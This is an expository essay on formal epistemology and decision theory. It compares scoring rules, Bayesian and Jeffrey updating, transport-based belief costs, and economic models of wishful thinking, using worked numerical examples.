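The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts, is the sum of the squared differences between p and the truth. Its φ is Σ q² − 1, so the extra expected penalty is the squared distance Σ (p − q)². For example, the belief (0.8, 0.2) has a Brier penalty of 0.08 if the first state is true and 1.28 if the second is. An agent with belief (0.5, 0.5) expects a penalty of 0.68 for that belief and 0.5 for its own. The difference, 0.18, is the squared distance in the first table above. The logarithmic penalty −ln p(s) gives reverse relative entropy in the same way.

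A strictly proper rule does not always give a cost that is strictly convex in the new belief p, because a Bregman divergence is only guaranteed to be convex in its first argument, which here is q. For example, the spherical score, 1 − p(s)/√(Σ p²), is strictly proper. If q assigns probability 1 to the first state, the cost is 1 for adopting (0, 1), 0.293 for adopting (0.5, 0.5), and 0.684 for adopting the belief halfway between them. If the cost were convex, the halfway belief's cost would be at most 0.646, the average of the other two.

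### An alternative to Jeffrey's rule

In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the norm that an agent should approximate the truth. In a companion paper, they argued that only quadratic penalties such as the Brier score keep an agent who follows this norm out of three kinds of dilemma. From these premises, they derive that beliefs must obey the probability axioms and that an agent who rules out some states must conditionalise.

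The second result agrees with Bayes' rule, although minimising squared distance does not, because Leitgeb and Pettigrew drop the states that the agent has ruled out from the expected penalty. In the earlier example, q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the agent learns that the first state is false, so the agent minimises 0.3·S(p, 2) + 0.2·S(p, 3). Because the score is strictly proper, the best belief has the same odds as the weights, which gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), as Bayes' rule requires.

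An agent who minimises squared distance still gives the first state a weight of 0.5 in the expected Brier penalty, although the new belief must assign it probability zero. If the first state were true, the penalty would be 1 + p₂² + p₃², which is lowest when p₂ and p₃ are equal. Including the excluded state therefore makes the agent favour a more even split between the other two, which is why the agent moved to (0, 0.55, 0.45).

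When evidence resets a probability without ruling anything out, every state stays in the expectation. The norm then requires the belief nearest to q in squared distance. This belief changes the probabilities of all states in a group by the same amount, unless that would make one negative. Suppose q is (0.6, 0.38, 0.02) and the agent learns that the first state has probability 0.9. The new belief is (0.9, 0.1, 0), whereas Jeffrey's rule gives (0.9, 0.095, 0.005).

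Judged by the old belief, the new rule does only slightly better than Jeffrey's rule here, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.6640 for (0.9, 0.1, 0) against 0.6667 for the belief that Jeffrey's rule gives. The gain is similarly small in Leitgeb and Pettigrew's own example. Someone sees a distant figure who is Paul, Jeff or Taj, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and a better look lowers the probability that the figure is a man (Paul or Jeff) to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives (1/5, 3/10, 1/2) and their rule gives (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). They report expected penalties of 39/50 (0.78) for Jeffrey's rule and 35/54 (0.648) for theirs, but the penalty for theirs should be 7/9 (0.778), which is still lower by about 0.002.

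Setting a probability to zero also erases information. Suppose the agent at (0.9, 0.1, 0) learns that the report was mistaken and that the first state's probability is 0.6. The rule adds 0.15 to each of the other states and gives (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The third state started at 0.02 and is now more than seven times as probable, although the two reports cancel out. Jeffrey's rule, applied to both reports, would return the agent to q.

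Leitgeb and Pettigrew see it as a virtue that their rule can raise a probability from zero, which Jeffrey's rule cannot do. Under both rules, the result can depend on the order in which two reports arrive. Leitgeb and Pettigrew reply, following Marc Lange, that the same reset probability reflects a different experience when the agent starts from a different belief, so reversing the resets doesn't reverse the experiences.

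### A red car and a belief in ghosts

In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Levinstein argues that the rule is irrational and that we should reject the Brier score along with it. In his main example, a car is behind a door. You are almost sure that the car is blue rather than red, and almost sure that there are no ghosts. You consider the two questions unrelated. The door opens, and in fairly good light your probability that the car is red rises to 0.99.

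| Belief | Blue, ghosts | Blue, no ghosts | Red, ghosts | Red, no ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.000476 | 0.95 | 0.000025 | 0.0495 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.000005 | 0.009995 | 0.000495 | 0.989505 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.520 |

Under squared distance, seeing a red car raises the probability of ghosts from 0.0005 to 0.47. If you had become certain that the car was red and conditionalised, the probability of ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005.

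The result also depends on how finely you divide the states. If you distinguish ten equally likely kinds of ghost, ten ghost states have a red car, and each receives as much extra probability as the single red-car state without ghosts. The probability of ghosts then rises to 0.855. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.0005 no matter how many kinds you distinguish.

Levinstein's second example involves only ordinary events. A voter gives the president a 43% chance of re-election, but only 25% if unemployment rises. The voter then becomes 98% sure that unemployment will rise. Minimizing squared distance raises the president's chance of re-election to 44%, while Jeffrey's rule lowers it to about 25%.

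A defender of the Brier score could add Rigidity, the requirement that probabilities conditional on each group stay the same. Leitgeb and Pettigrew allow this. In their theory, the evidence sets the constraints, and the agent uses the accuracy norm only to choose among the beliefs that satisfy them. They see no general reason to impose Rigidity or to reject it. Levinstein finds the addition ad hoc. He argues that an agent whose ultimate aim is accuracy shouldn't give up expected accuracy to preserve its old conditional probabilities.

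Rigidity is easier to defend when it expresses something the agent knows, such as that the colour of a car has nothing to do with ghosts. But once the group totals and the conditional probabilities are both fixed, only one belief is possible, whichever cost is used. The example would then count neither for nor against the Brier score, even though the agent responds sensibly.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use the Brier score only to compare beliefs at one time. Levinstein objects with a case about Alice, who holds the original belief about the car and revises by Jeffrey's rule. Leopold holds the squared-distance belief from the table, and Jeff holds the one from Jeffrey's rule. If Alice had to take a pill that would give her one of these two beliefs, she would choose Leopold's, because she expects it to be more accurate. Yet if a glimpse of the car made her 99% sure that it was red,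 she would adopt Jeff's. This argument is weaker than the one about ghosts, because the glimpse, unlike the pill, gives Alice evidence and therefore a reason to stop judging beliefs by her old expectations. Levinstein acknowledges that her old belief is outdated after the glimpse, and calls his further argument "rough-and-ready".

Alice's preference for Leopold still shows that the Brier score depends on how a forecaster spreads probability over the false states. She is 95% sure that the car is blue and that there are no ghosts. If she is right, Leopold and Jeff both gave the truth a probability of about 0.01. But Leopold's Brier penalty is 1.47 and Jeff's is 1.96, because Leopold splits his error between two false states and Jeff puts nearly all of his on one.

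### The case for the logarithmic score

Levinstein proves that the logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey's rule, as expected, because it generates reverse relative entropy. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true state.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives an example to show that a score should have this feature. Someone tosses a coin, and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The three outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy assigns them probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Beatrice assigns them (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads. The Brier score penalises Amy by 0.14 and Beatrice by 0.135, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. The logarithmic score penalises both by 0.357.

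McCutcheon also explains the score in terms of information. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is the number of bits an agent gains on learning the truth, so the penalty is lower when the agent's belief already contains more of that information. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/4 gains 2 bits if it rains, since the probability of rain quadruples to 1. If it stays dry, the forecaster gains 0.415 bits.

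Another argument against the Brier score is that learning something true can make a belief score worse. Suppose the first of three states is true and an agent has the belief (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). It learns that the third state is false and conditionalises, which gives (0.18, 0.82, 0). The probability of the true state rises, but the Brier penalty also rises, from 1.215 to 1.339, while the logarithmic penalty falls from 2.30 to 1.70. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argue on grounds like these that the Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls this conclusion "somewhat hasty". A defender can answer that true evidence is sometimes misleading. The agent has become much more confident in a false state, and it could not have expected this when it conditionalised.

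The logarithmic score has its own weakness, since it can't explain why beliefs should obey the probability axioms. If probabilities didn't have to add up to one, an agent could give every state probability 1 and never incur a penalty. McCutcheon assumes the axioms instead. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021) concludes more generally that no measure in the literature yields both the probability axioms and conditionalising.

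Critics also complain that the logarithmic penalty is infinite when an agent gives probability zero to something that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten thought that this was far too harsh for a small mistake about a very improbable state, and that there is usually no good reason to choose a probability of 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰. McCutcheon replies that an agent can easily avoid an infinite penalty, since the penalty is only about 40 bits even for an outcome given a probability of one in a trillion. An agent who really gave the truth probability zero would keep betting against it however much it lost.

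The dispute continues on other grounds. Pettigrew later proposed an axiom that makes accuracy depend partly on calibration. An agent is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims they consider 70% likely are true. Levinstein replies in *Accuracy Uncomposed* that an accuracy theory should explain why calibration is valuable instead of assuming that it is. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson doubt the whole approach because they find counterexamples to the standard scoring rules throughout the history of science.

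The car and election examples are the strongest objections to using squared distance as the cost. They don't depend on extreme probabilities alone, and the only available fix makes the cost irrelevant. But they count against squared distance only as a rule for revising beliefs after evidence, so the Brier score can still be a reasonable way to grade forecasts once the truth is known.

### How far apart are the states?

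The Brier and logarithmic scores both ignore whether a false state resembles the true one. Suppose the states are 0, 1 and 10 millimetres of rain tomorrow, and q is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A forecaster could move a probability of 0.1 from no rain to either 1 millimetre or 10 millimetres. The second change matters far more to anyone worried about flooding, but most of the costs discussed so far are the same for both.

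| Cost | To (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | To (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Squared distance | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last row comes from the optimal transport problem. Let c(s, t) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from state s to state t. A transport plan π specifies the amount π(s, t) that goes from each s to each t. The amounts that leave s, including what stays there, must add up to q(s), and the amounts that arrive at t must add up to p(t). The transport cost is the lowest total any plan can achieve:

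W(p, q) = min over π of Σ c(s, t)·π(s, t)

When c is the ordinary distance between states, the minimum transport cost is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Moving 0.1 of the probability over a distance of 1 adds 0.1 to the transport cost, and moving it over a distance of 10 adds 1. If all distinct states were one unit apart, the optimal plan would leave as much probability in place as possible, and the minimum transport cost would equal total variation.

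Unlike squared distance, Wasserstein-1 satisfies the triangle inequality, so an agent can't reduce the total cost by changing its belief in small steps. It also gives a finite cost to every move, including moves to states to which q assigned zero probability.

Transport distance, used as a rule for learning, departs even further from Bayes' rule than squared distance does. If the agent learns that it will rain, minimising transport distance moves all the probability of no rain to the closest remaining state, 1 millimetre. This gives (0, 0.9, 0.1), at a cost of 0.8, whereas Bayes' rule gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), at a cost of 4.4. Philosophers call the first kind of update *imaging*, and use it for supposing that something had been different. It suits a question such as what tomorrow would be like if a dry day were made slightly wetter. But news that it will rain gives the agent no reason to think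 that 1 millimetre has become more likely relative to 10.

### Why transport costs allow ties

On a finite set of states, the transport cost is always convex in p. Mixing the cheapest plans for two beliefs gives a plan for the mixture of those beliefs. The cost of this plan is the average of the two original costs, so the cheapest plan for the mixture has at most that cost. But the transport cost is never strictly convex. The total cost and the restrictions on π are both linear, so the transport cost is piecewise linear in p, and on each piece the cost of a mixture is exactly the average. This holds for any c, including the squared distance between states.

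The resulting ties can include very different beliefs. Suppose the expected rainfall under q is 1.1 millimetres, and the agent learns that the correct figure is 2.1. If probability only moves towards higher rainfall, the Wasserstein-1 cost equals the rise in the expectation. Every belief reached this way with an expectation of 2.1 therefore has a cost of exactly 1, the minimum for that expectation. These beliefs range from (0.79, 0, 0.21) to (0, 0.878, 0.122), so the agent might give a dry day a probability of 0.79 or rule it out.

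With continuous states, whether the transport cost is strictly convex in p depends on c. If q has a density and c is the squared distance, the optimal plan sends the probability at almost every point to a single destination. Mixing the optimal plans for two different beliefs would split some of that probability between two destinations, so the mixed plan is not optimal and the transport cost is strictly convex in p. Wasserstein-1 can still produce ties, because moving one unit of probability two steps adds the same amount to the total as moving two units one step each.

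Entropic smoothing removes the ties on a finite set by adding ε·Σ π·ln π to the cost of each plan, where ε is a small positive number. The extra term is lower for plans that spread probability over several routes. It is strictly convex in π, so when two plans differ, their mixture has a strictly lower cost than the average of their costs. Plans for different beliefs always differ, so the smoothed cost is strictly convex in p.

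But smoothing also moves the lowest-cost belief away from q. In the rain example with ε = 1, the lowest-cost belief for an agent who has learned nothing is about (0.612, 0.288, 0.100), because spreading probability between the two nearby states lowers the total cost. With ε = 0.1, the shift is less than 0.0001. To make the cost zero only at q, we can instead add ε times the relative entropy of p with respect to q to the original transport cost. After the agent learns that the expected rainfall is 2.1 millimetres, this cost selects (0.704, 0.096, 0.200) for every positive ε. However, the cost is again infinite for any belief that gives positive probability to a state ruled out by q.

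### Making certainty infinitely expensive

Under plain transport, becoming certain has a finite cost. In the rain example, moving all the probability to no rain costs 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. *A Transport-Based Geometry of Belief-Cost* (Caraffa, 2026) adjusts the transport cost so that an agent with limited resources cannot become certain. In this theory, beliefs are smooth probability densities with finite variance over a continuous quantity, such as an object's position. Caraffa measures the knowledge in a belief by its negative entropy, −H, in units called nats.

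The theory rests on two postulates:

- *The cost is a priced form of transport.* An agent changes its belief along a path, and each small step costs its transport length multiplied by a price. The price can depend on the current belief but not on the direction of the step.
- *The price is uniform.* Along the steepest route to more knowledge, one nat costs the same everywhere.

Caraffa presents both as choices that a reader could reject. He motivates them with physical results about the energy needed to erase information, or to move a probability distribution in a limited time, but the proofs don't use these results.

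Caraffa measures the length of a step with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of the transport cost when c is squared distance. A theorem in the paper shows that, among the Wasserstein distances, only this one supports the geometry of angles and curvature that the theory requires. The distance between two normal distributions on a line is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

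The main theorem determines the price from the Fisher information, J = ∫ |∇p|²/p, which is large for sharply peaked beliefs and equals 1/σ² for a normal distribution. By the Otto identity, a known result, the maximum rate at which knowledge grows per unit of Wasserstein-2 distance is √J. Multiplying lengths by a price divides this rate by it, so the resulting rate is constant exactly when the price is proportional to √J. Caraffa writes the price as √(2cJ), where the constant c only sets the unit of cost.

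For normal distributions, each halving of the standard deviation then costs the same amount, √(2c)·ln 2, which is 1.386 when c = 2. Under plain Wasserstein-2 distance, going from a standard deviation of 8 to 4 costs 4, the next halving costs 2, and going all the way from 8 to certainty costs 8. Under Caraffa's cost, reaching certainty would cost an infinite amount, because it would take infinitely many halvings and each costs the same. If the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, each doubling of the data costs 0.693 when c = 2.

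A second theorem covers beliefs of any shape. Any path between two beliefs costs at least √(2c) times the difference in their entropies. A completely certain belief has an entropy of minus infinity, so certainty is infinitely far away. This property alone doesn't determine the price, because certainty is also infinitely far away when J in the formula is raised to any power greater than 1. The uniform-price postulate is needed to select the exponent 1.

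The third result is that if a belief keeps its shape and changes only its mean and standard deviation, the possible beliefs form a surface with constant negative curvature. The lowest-cost path between two of them can then pass through greater uncertainty. Suppose an agent's belief has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent wants to move its mean from 0 to 10. With c = 2, keeping the standard deviation at 1 costs 20, while gradually widening it to about 5.1 and then narrowing it back to 1 costs 9.25. Caraffa proves that this surface is most strongly curved for normal distributions. For Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the curvature is half as strong.

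Caraffa conjectures that certainty is at a finite distance unless the price grows at least as fast as √J near certainty, but proves this only for powers of J. The theory also leaves open what happens if the price depends on the direction of the step.

Unlike the nearest-belief rule, Caraffa's theory only assigns a cost to a change the agent makes by Bayes' rule, so transport and Bayes' rule don't conflict. The theory also doesn't explain which belief an agent would choose if it weighed this cost against something else. Caraffa shows that under suitable conditions a best belief exists and is less than certain, but whether it is unique remains open.

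## How far will a wish pull a belief against the cost?

A person waiting for a medical result can feel better today by expecting good news. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, build a theory of belief on this benefit. They follow the economist William Stanley Jevons in assuming that people care about the future because anticipating it affects how they feel now. Their agent chooses an action and a belief together, to maximise

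E_p[u] − θ·D(p‖q)

where D is relative entropy and q is the belief an objective observer would hold. (The θ in their own formulas is the inverse of the penalty weight used here.) They choose relative entropy because it measures how easily someone who believed p could tell it apart from q. A belief is cheap if experience doesn't plainly contradict it.

### The exponential tilt

Fix the action for now, so that each state has a known utility u. Multiply each state's probability by e^(u/θ), and divide by the total Z = Σ q·e^(u/θ) so that the results add up to one. Call this belief p*. Its definition can be rearranged to give u = θ·ln(p*/q) + θ·ln Z in every state. Substituting this for u turns the agent's objective into

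θ·ln Z − θ·D(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only at p*. So the agent's best belief is p*, and any other belief falls short by θ times its relative entropy from p*.

This change from q to p*, called an exponential tilt, multiplies the odds between two states by e^(Δu/θ), where Δu is their difference in utility. Suppose a good state has utility 4, a bad one has utility 0, q gives the good state a probability of 0.3, and θ = 1. The tilt multiplies the good state's odds of 3 to 7 by e⁴, or about 54.6, which makes them 23.4 to 1. The agent is now 95.9% sure of the good state. The distortion costs 0.998 and raises expected utility from 1.2 to 3.836, for a net value of 2.838.

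Caplin and Leahy write that "wishful thinking is not magical thinking", since improbable events remain improbable and impossible ones remain impossible. Impossible events always remain impossible under the tilt, because it multiplies their prior probability of zero. Whether improbable events remain improbable depends on the stakes. In their main illustration the utilities differ by 2θ, and a chance of one in a thousand rises only to about 0.007. If the utilities differed by 10θ, it would rise to 0.957.

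With two states, the gap between p and q is largest when q gives the good state odds of 1 to e^(Δ/2θ), where Δ is the difference in utility. The tilt then reverses the odds. In Caplin and Leahy's illustration, this happens when q is 0.269 and p is 0.731. The gap is small when the good state is nearly certain, because its probability can't rise much further, and when it is very improbable, because even a large change in the odds adds little probability.

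### Same beliefs, different choices

Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, had derived the same tilt without a cost, from assumptions about how payoffs distort beliefs. Mayraz assumes that the distortion never turns a zero probability positive or a positive one into zero, that it changes continuously with the payoffs, and that it doesn't depend on how the states are labelled. The odds within an event are also assumed to depend only on the payoffs in that event, and adding a constant to every payoff is assumed to have no effect. Together, these assumptions imply that the log odds shift by ψ times the difference in payoffs, where ψ corresponds to 1/θ and is negative for a pessimist.

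Mayraz's agent takes the tilted belief as given and maximises expected utility under it, without subtracting a penalty. Suppose a picnic is worth 4 in sunshine and 0 in rain, staying at home is worth 3 in either case, and the chance of sunshine is 0.3. An agent who has resolved to go on the picnic is 95.9% sure of sunshine and expects 3.84 from the picnic, so it goes. If the same agent had resolved to stay at home, the weather wouldn't matter to it, so it would keep the probability at 0.3, expect 1.2 from a picnic and stay at home. Both plans are therefore self-confirming. Caplin and Leahy's agent subtracts the penalty for changing its belief, which reduces the value of the picnic to 2.84, so it stays at home.

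Without a penalty for distorting beliefs, Mayraz also shows, heavier punishment can encourage crime. Suppose an offender has an even chance of being caught and loses 1 unit of utility if caught. With θ = 1, the tilt lowers the perceived chance of capture to 0.269, so the expected loss is 0.269. If the offender would lose 4 units, the perceived chance drops to 0.018 and the expected loss to 0.072. Subtracting the penalty for the distortion reverses this result, making the crime worth −0.380 with the light punishment and −0.675 with the heavy one.

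Bracha and Brown (2010), in *Affective Decision Making*, model the choice of belief and action as a game between two mental processes. A rational process chooses how much insurance to buy, given the perceived risk. An emotional process chooses the perceived risk, given the insurance, and incurs a strictly convex cost that is lowest at the base rate. They justify this shape by arguing that people search their memories for reasons to believe what they want, and that supporting anecdotes are harder to find the further the belief is from the base rate. As the belief approaches certainty, the cost goes to infinity faster than the utility at stake, because the agent can buy or sell any amount of insurance.

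Both processes can be described as maximising the same function, expected utility minus the mental cost. This function has a single peak when either the belief or the level of insurance is fixed, but it can have several when both vary. Strict convexity therefore guarantees one best belief for each action, but it doesn't guarantee that only one combination of belief and action is stable. Bracha and Brown use the model to explain why campaigns that stress how large a loss could be may reduce demand for insurance, since a larger loss gives people a stronger motive to disbelieve it.

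### Solving for any f-divergence

Burgh and Melo extend the tilt to other f-divergences by a method that reduces the problem to one unknown. Write f in the form that is lowest at 1, such as t·ln t − t + 1 for relative entropy. Now imagine that the agent has to pay a price λ for each unit of probability. In each state it would choose the ratio t = p/q that maximises

t·(u − λ) − θ·f(t)

The best ratio depends only on x = (u − λ)/θ. It is the slope at x of the convex conjugate of f, defined as f*(x) = max over t of x·t − f(t). The price then has to make the probabilities add up to one:

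Σ q·f*′((u − λ)/θ) = 1

A state whose utility equals λ keeps its old probability, since the slope of f* at zero is 1. States with higher utility gain probability and those with lower utility lose it, so λ lies between the highest and lowest utilities. For relative entropy, the slope of f* at x is e^x, and the solution is again the exponential tilt.

The table applies this method to utilities of 4 and 0, with q = 0.3 for the good state. The last column halves chi-squared and doubles the Hellinger cost, so that all four costs nearly match for very small moves.

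| Cost | p/q | λ | Good state, θ = 1 | Good state, rescaled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | e^x | 2.838 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Hellinger (squared) | 1/(1 − x)² | 3.557 | 0.966 | 0.895 |
| Reverse relative entropy | 1/(1 − x) | 3.357 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Chi-squared | 1 + x/2, or 0 if negative | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1 |

When the costs are scaled to match for small changes in belief, chi-squared restrains the agent least and lets it become certain of the good state. Without this scaling, at θ = 1, chi-squared seems to restrain the wish most and the Hellinger cost least, but this is mostly because the costs are in different units.

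The chi-squared solution is simple enough to write out. As long as no state's probability reaches zero, λ is the expected utility under q, and

p = q·(1 + (u − E_q[u])/(2θ))

The agent then values an action at its mean utility plus the variance of that utility divided by 4θ. In the example, that is 1.2 + 3.36/4 = 2.04.

Burgh and Melo infer that a wishful agent chooses the riskiest available action. This is too strong, because the mean still counts, and the agent would take a sure 3 over this gamble. Their better illustration has two equally likely states and three actions, which pay (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4). With chi-squared and θ = 1, each action is worth exactly 3, so the agent is indifferent, although the sure action's mean under q is higher by 1. The agent becomes certain of the first state if it takes the first action and of the second state if it takes the third. If it takes the sure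 action, it keeps even odds.

The penalty for distorting a belief matters when comparing actions. In an example from Caplin and Leahy, doing a chore today costs 1, while postponing it costs 0.5 if tomorrow turns out free and 2 if it turns out busy, with even odds. At θ = 1, the agent comes to believe it has an 82% chance of being free and expects a cost of 0.77. Caplin and Leahy compare this figure with 1 and conclude that the agent procrastinates. But their own objective also includes a penalty for the distorted belief, which brings the total to 0.992. This is still below 1, so the agent postpones the chore, but at θ = 1.1 it would do the chore today.

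### Dismissing bad states and believing impossible ones

To become certain of the good state, a wishful agent must assign zero probability to a bad state that has positive probability under q. The agent can do this only if the marginal cost of lowering the bad state's probability stays finite as that probability approaches zero, as it does for chi-squared but not for relative entropy. For f-divergences, this means that f must have a finite slope at zero. The agent then assigns zero probability to every state whose utility is at or below λ + θ·f′(0). Burgh and Melo call this cognitive censorship.

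The opposite mistake, called cognitive emergence, is to believe in a state that q rules out. For such a state the ratio p/q is infinite, so the cost depends on the slope of f at infinity and is finite if that slope is finite. Only a state tied for the highest utility can emerge in this way, because the agent does best by putting any probability it creates there.

| Cost | Slope of f at zero | Slope of f at infinity | Can dismiss a bad state | Can believe an impossible one |
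|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | −∞ | ∞ | no | no |
| Chi-squared | −2 | ∞ | yes | no |
| Hellinger (squared) | −∞ | 1 | no | yes |
| Reverse relative entropy | −∞ | 1 | no | yes |
| Σ (p − q)²/(p + q) | −3 | 1 | yes | yes |

With two states, an agent with a chi-squared cost becomes certain of the good state when q's probability for that state, multiplied by the difference in utility, is at least 2θ. For utilities of 4 and 0 and θ = 1, this happens when q gives the good state a probability of at least 1/2. An agent with the cost in the last row would become certain of the good state for any q, even one that gives that state zero probability.

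Burgh and Melo illustrate emergence with an investor who can buy a safe asset worth 1 or a risky one worth either 4 or 0. Experts say the risky asset has no chance of paying 4. With reverse relative entropy and θ = 1, the investor still gives that outcome a probability of 3/4. The expected payoff is then 3 and the belief costs ln 4, so the investor values the risky asset at 3 − ln 4, or about 1.61, and buys it. Burgh and Melo suggest that this could help explain the success of cryptocurrency scams.

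In general, this investor gives an impossible prize a probability of 1 − θ/Δ if the gain Δ exceeds θ, and zero otherwise, and so believes larger promises more firmly. At θ = 1, a promise of 100 units would get a probability of 99%, which seems a poor description of even the most gullible investor. The investor's belief also may not be unique. If a swindler offers two impossible jackpots of the same size, reverse relative entropy doesn't determine how the investor divides the probability between them, because the cost is strictly convex only over the states to which q gives positive probability.

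The slopes also affect how the agent treats states that are merely rare. Suppose q gives a good state a probability of 0.001 and its utility is higher by 10θ. A wishful agent raises this probability to 0.957 under relative entropy and 0.900 under reverse relative entropy, but only to 0.006 under chi-squared. Of the three costs, chi-squared therefore best keeps the agent from expecting an unlikely gain, though it also lets the agent ignore a serious danger.

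### Adding evidence

So far the agent has not learned anything. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, let it make an observation and weigh three things: what it would like to believe, how well a belief explains the observation, and how far the belief is from the prior q. When the wish is linear in the belief, the agent maximises

E_p[u] + α·E_p[ln L] − θ·D(p‖q)

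Here D is relative entropy, L is the probability of the observation in each state, and α is the weight on explaining it. This is the earlier problem with u + α·ln L in place of u, so the exponential tilt gives the answer immediately:

new belief ∝ prior × L^(α/θ) × e^(u/θ)

If the agent has no wish and α = θ, this is Bayes' rule. If α is smaller than θ, the agent underreacts to evidence, and if α is larger, it overreacts. Without a wish, the formula is Grether's rule with the prior at full weight and the signal raised to the power α/θ. The distorted reference belief discussed earlier could not produce this combination.

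When α = θ and there is a wish, the result is the Bayesian posterior multiplied by e^(u/θ). *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) allows any increasing function of utility in place of the exponential, a form that comes from Kovach's *Twisting the truth* (2020).

In the next table's example, the hoped-for state has a prior of 0.3 and is worth 1 unit more than the other state. The evidence is four times as likely in one state as in the other.

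| Agent | Evidence against the hope | Evidence for the hope |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.097 | 0.632 |
| α = 1, θ = 1 | 0.226 | 0.823 |
| α = 2, θ = 1 | 0.068 | 0.949 |
| α = 1, θ = 5 | 0.284 | 0.409 |

Hyland and Albarracin call the term with α "accuracy", but putting more weight on explaining the data can move a belief further from the one the data justify. For example, an agent with α = 2 and θ = 1 counts the same observation twice, so its belief after bad news is too pessimistic even though it is a wishful thinker.

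Hyland and Albarracin illustrate the formula with simulations, not data about people. In one, the agent starts with a belief of 0.3, and they vary the strength of the evidence and set θ and α to values from 1 to 10. A larger θ keeps the belief near the prior, and a larger α makes it more sensitive to the evidence. In another, the agent chooses between evidence that supports its wish but requires a large change in belief and evidence that contradicts its wish but is close to its prior. It chooses the supporting evidence until θ passes a threshold, then switches to the contradicting evidence. The agent knows the content of each piece of evidence before choosing, whereas someone choosing a newspaper can only guess.

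In their last simulation, two agents have the same prior and evidence but opposite wishes. They end up far apart when θ or α is small, and closer together as either grows. Under the formula, if each agent values its favoured state one unit of utility above the other, their odds differ by a factor of e^(2/θ), whatever α is. Raising θ brings the agents closer by shrinking this factor. Raising α leaves the factor unchanged but pushes both agents towards certainty in the same state, where a large ratio of odds is only a small difference in probability.

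The two agents move in opposite directions from their shared prior only if the evidence is weak. With α = 1, the evidence must be less than e (about 2.7) times as likely in one state as in the other. Stronger evidence moves both agents in the same direction, whatever θ is.

### Halfway between two beliefs

An agent without a wish, and with α less than θ, stops somewhere between its prior q and the Bayesian posterior b. Let w = α/θ. Since L is proportional to b/q, the new belief is proportional to

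q^(1−w)·b^w

This is a weighted geometric average, scaled so the probabilities add up to one. It is also the belief p that minimises (1 − w)·D(p‖q) + w·D(p‖b), the weighted sum of the relative entropies from the two beliefs.

If we reverse the order of the arguments in both terms, the best compromise is the arithmetic average (1 − w)·q + w·b. The part of the reversed sum that depends on p is the expected value of −ln p under this average. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the expectation is lowest when p equals the average.

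Saying that someone moved "halfway" to the Bayesian answer assumes a particular cost, because the halfway point can vary widely from one cost to another. Suppose the prior gives a state a probability of 0.01 and Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.9. Halfway is 0.455 by the arithmetic average but only about 0.23 by the geometric average, which works on the odds. These are 1 to 99 and 9 to 1, and the square root of their product is about 0.30 to 1. Halfway is 0.39 under the Hellinger cost and 0.10 under chi-squared.

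The averages also give different results when signals arrive in sequence. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and receives a signal that favours a state by 9 to 1, then one that counts against it by 9 to 1. Each time, the agent moves halfway to the Bayesian answer. It returns to 0.5 if it uses the geometric average. If it uses the arithmetic average, it moves to 0.7 and then to 0.453, so it ends up thinking the state is less likely than it did at the start, even though the signals cancel out.

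The geometric average of the prior and the posterior gives a state zero probability if either of them does, even when the posterior has very little weight. The arithmetic average does so only if both do, so an agent that averages arithmetically can keep believing in something that the evidence has refuted.

### Can choices reveal a distorted belief?

For relative entropy, the value of an action under the agent's best belief is θ·ln E_q[e^(u/θ)]. Ranking actions by this value gives the same order as ranking them by E_q[e^(u/θ)]. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) therefore describes Caplin and Leahy's agent as behaving exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with this convex transformation of utility. The same formula with the sign of θ reversed describes a cautious agent.

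Suppose someone's utility is the logarithm of their wealth and θ = 1. Then e^(u/θ) is their wealth, and the wishful thinker makes the same choices as a person with accurate beliefs who doesn't mind risk. An observer therefore can't tell from their choices whether a bold investment came from optimism or from indifference to risk.

Burgh and Melo claim this equivalence for f-divergences in general, but their transformed utility contains λ, which changes with the action. With a fixed transformation, the equivalence fails for chi-squared. At θ = 1, the chi-squared agent is indifferent between a sure 3 and an even chance of 4 or 0. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or nothing. An expected-utility maximiser would remain indifferent, since the coin affects both options equally. The chi-squared agent prefers the 3, because it values the 3 with the coin at 2.06 and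 the gamble with the coin at 1.75.

Up to scale, relative entropy is the only f-divergence for which a fixed transformation of payoffs always makes a wishful agent's choices match those of an expected-utility maximiser. Adding a constant to every payoff raises the value of an action by that constant under any f-divergence, and the only expected-utility maximisers who behave this way have linear or exponential utility. An observer can therefore identify some wishful agents from their choices, but not those with a relative entropy cost, the kind economists most often assume.

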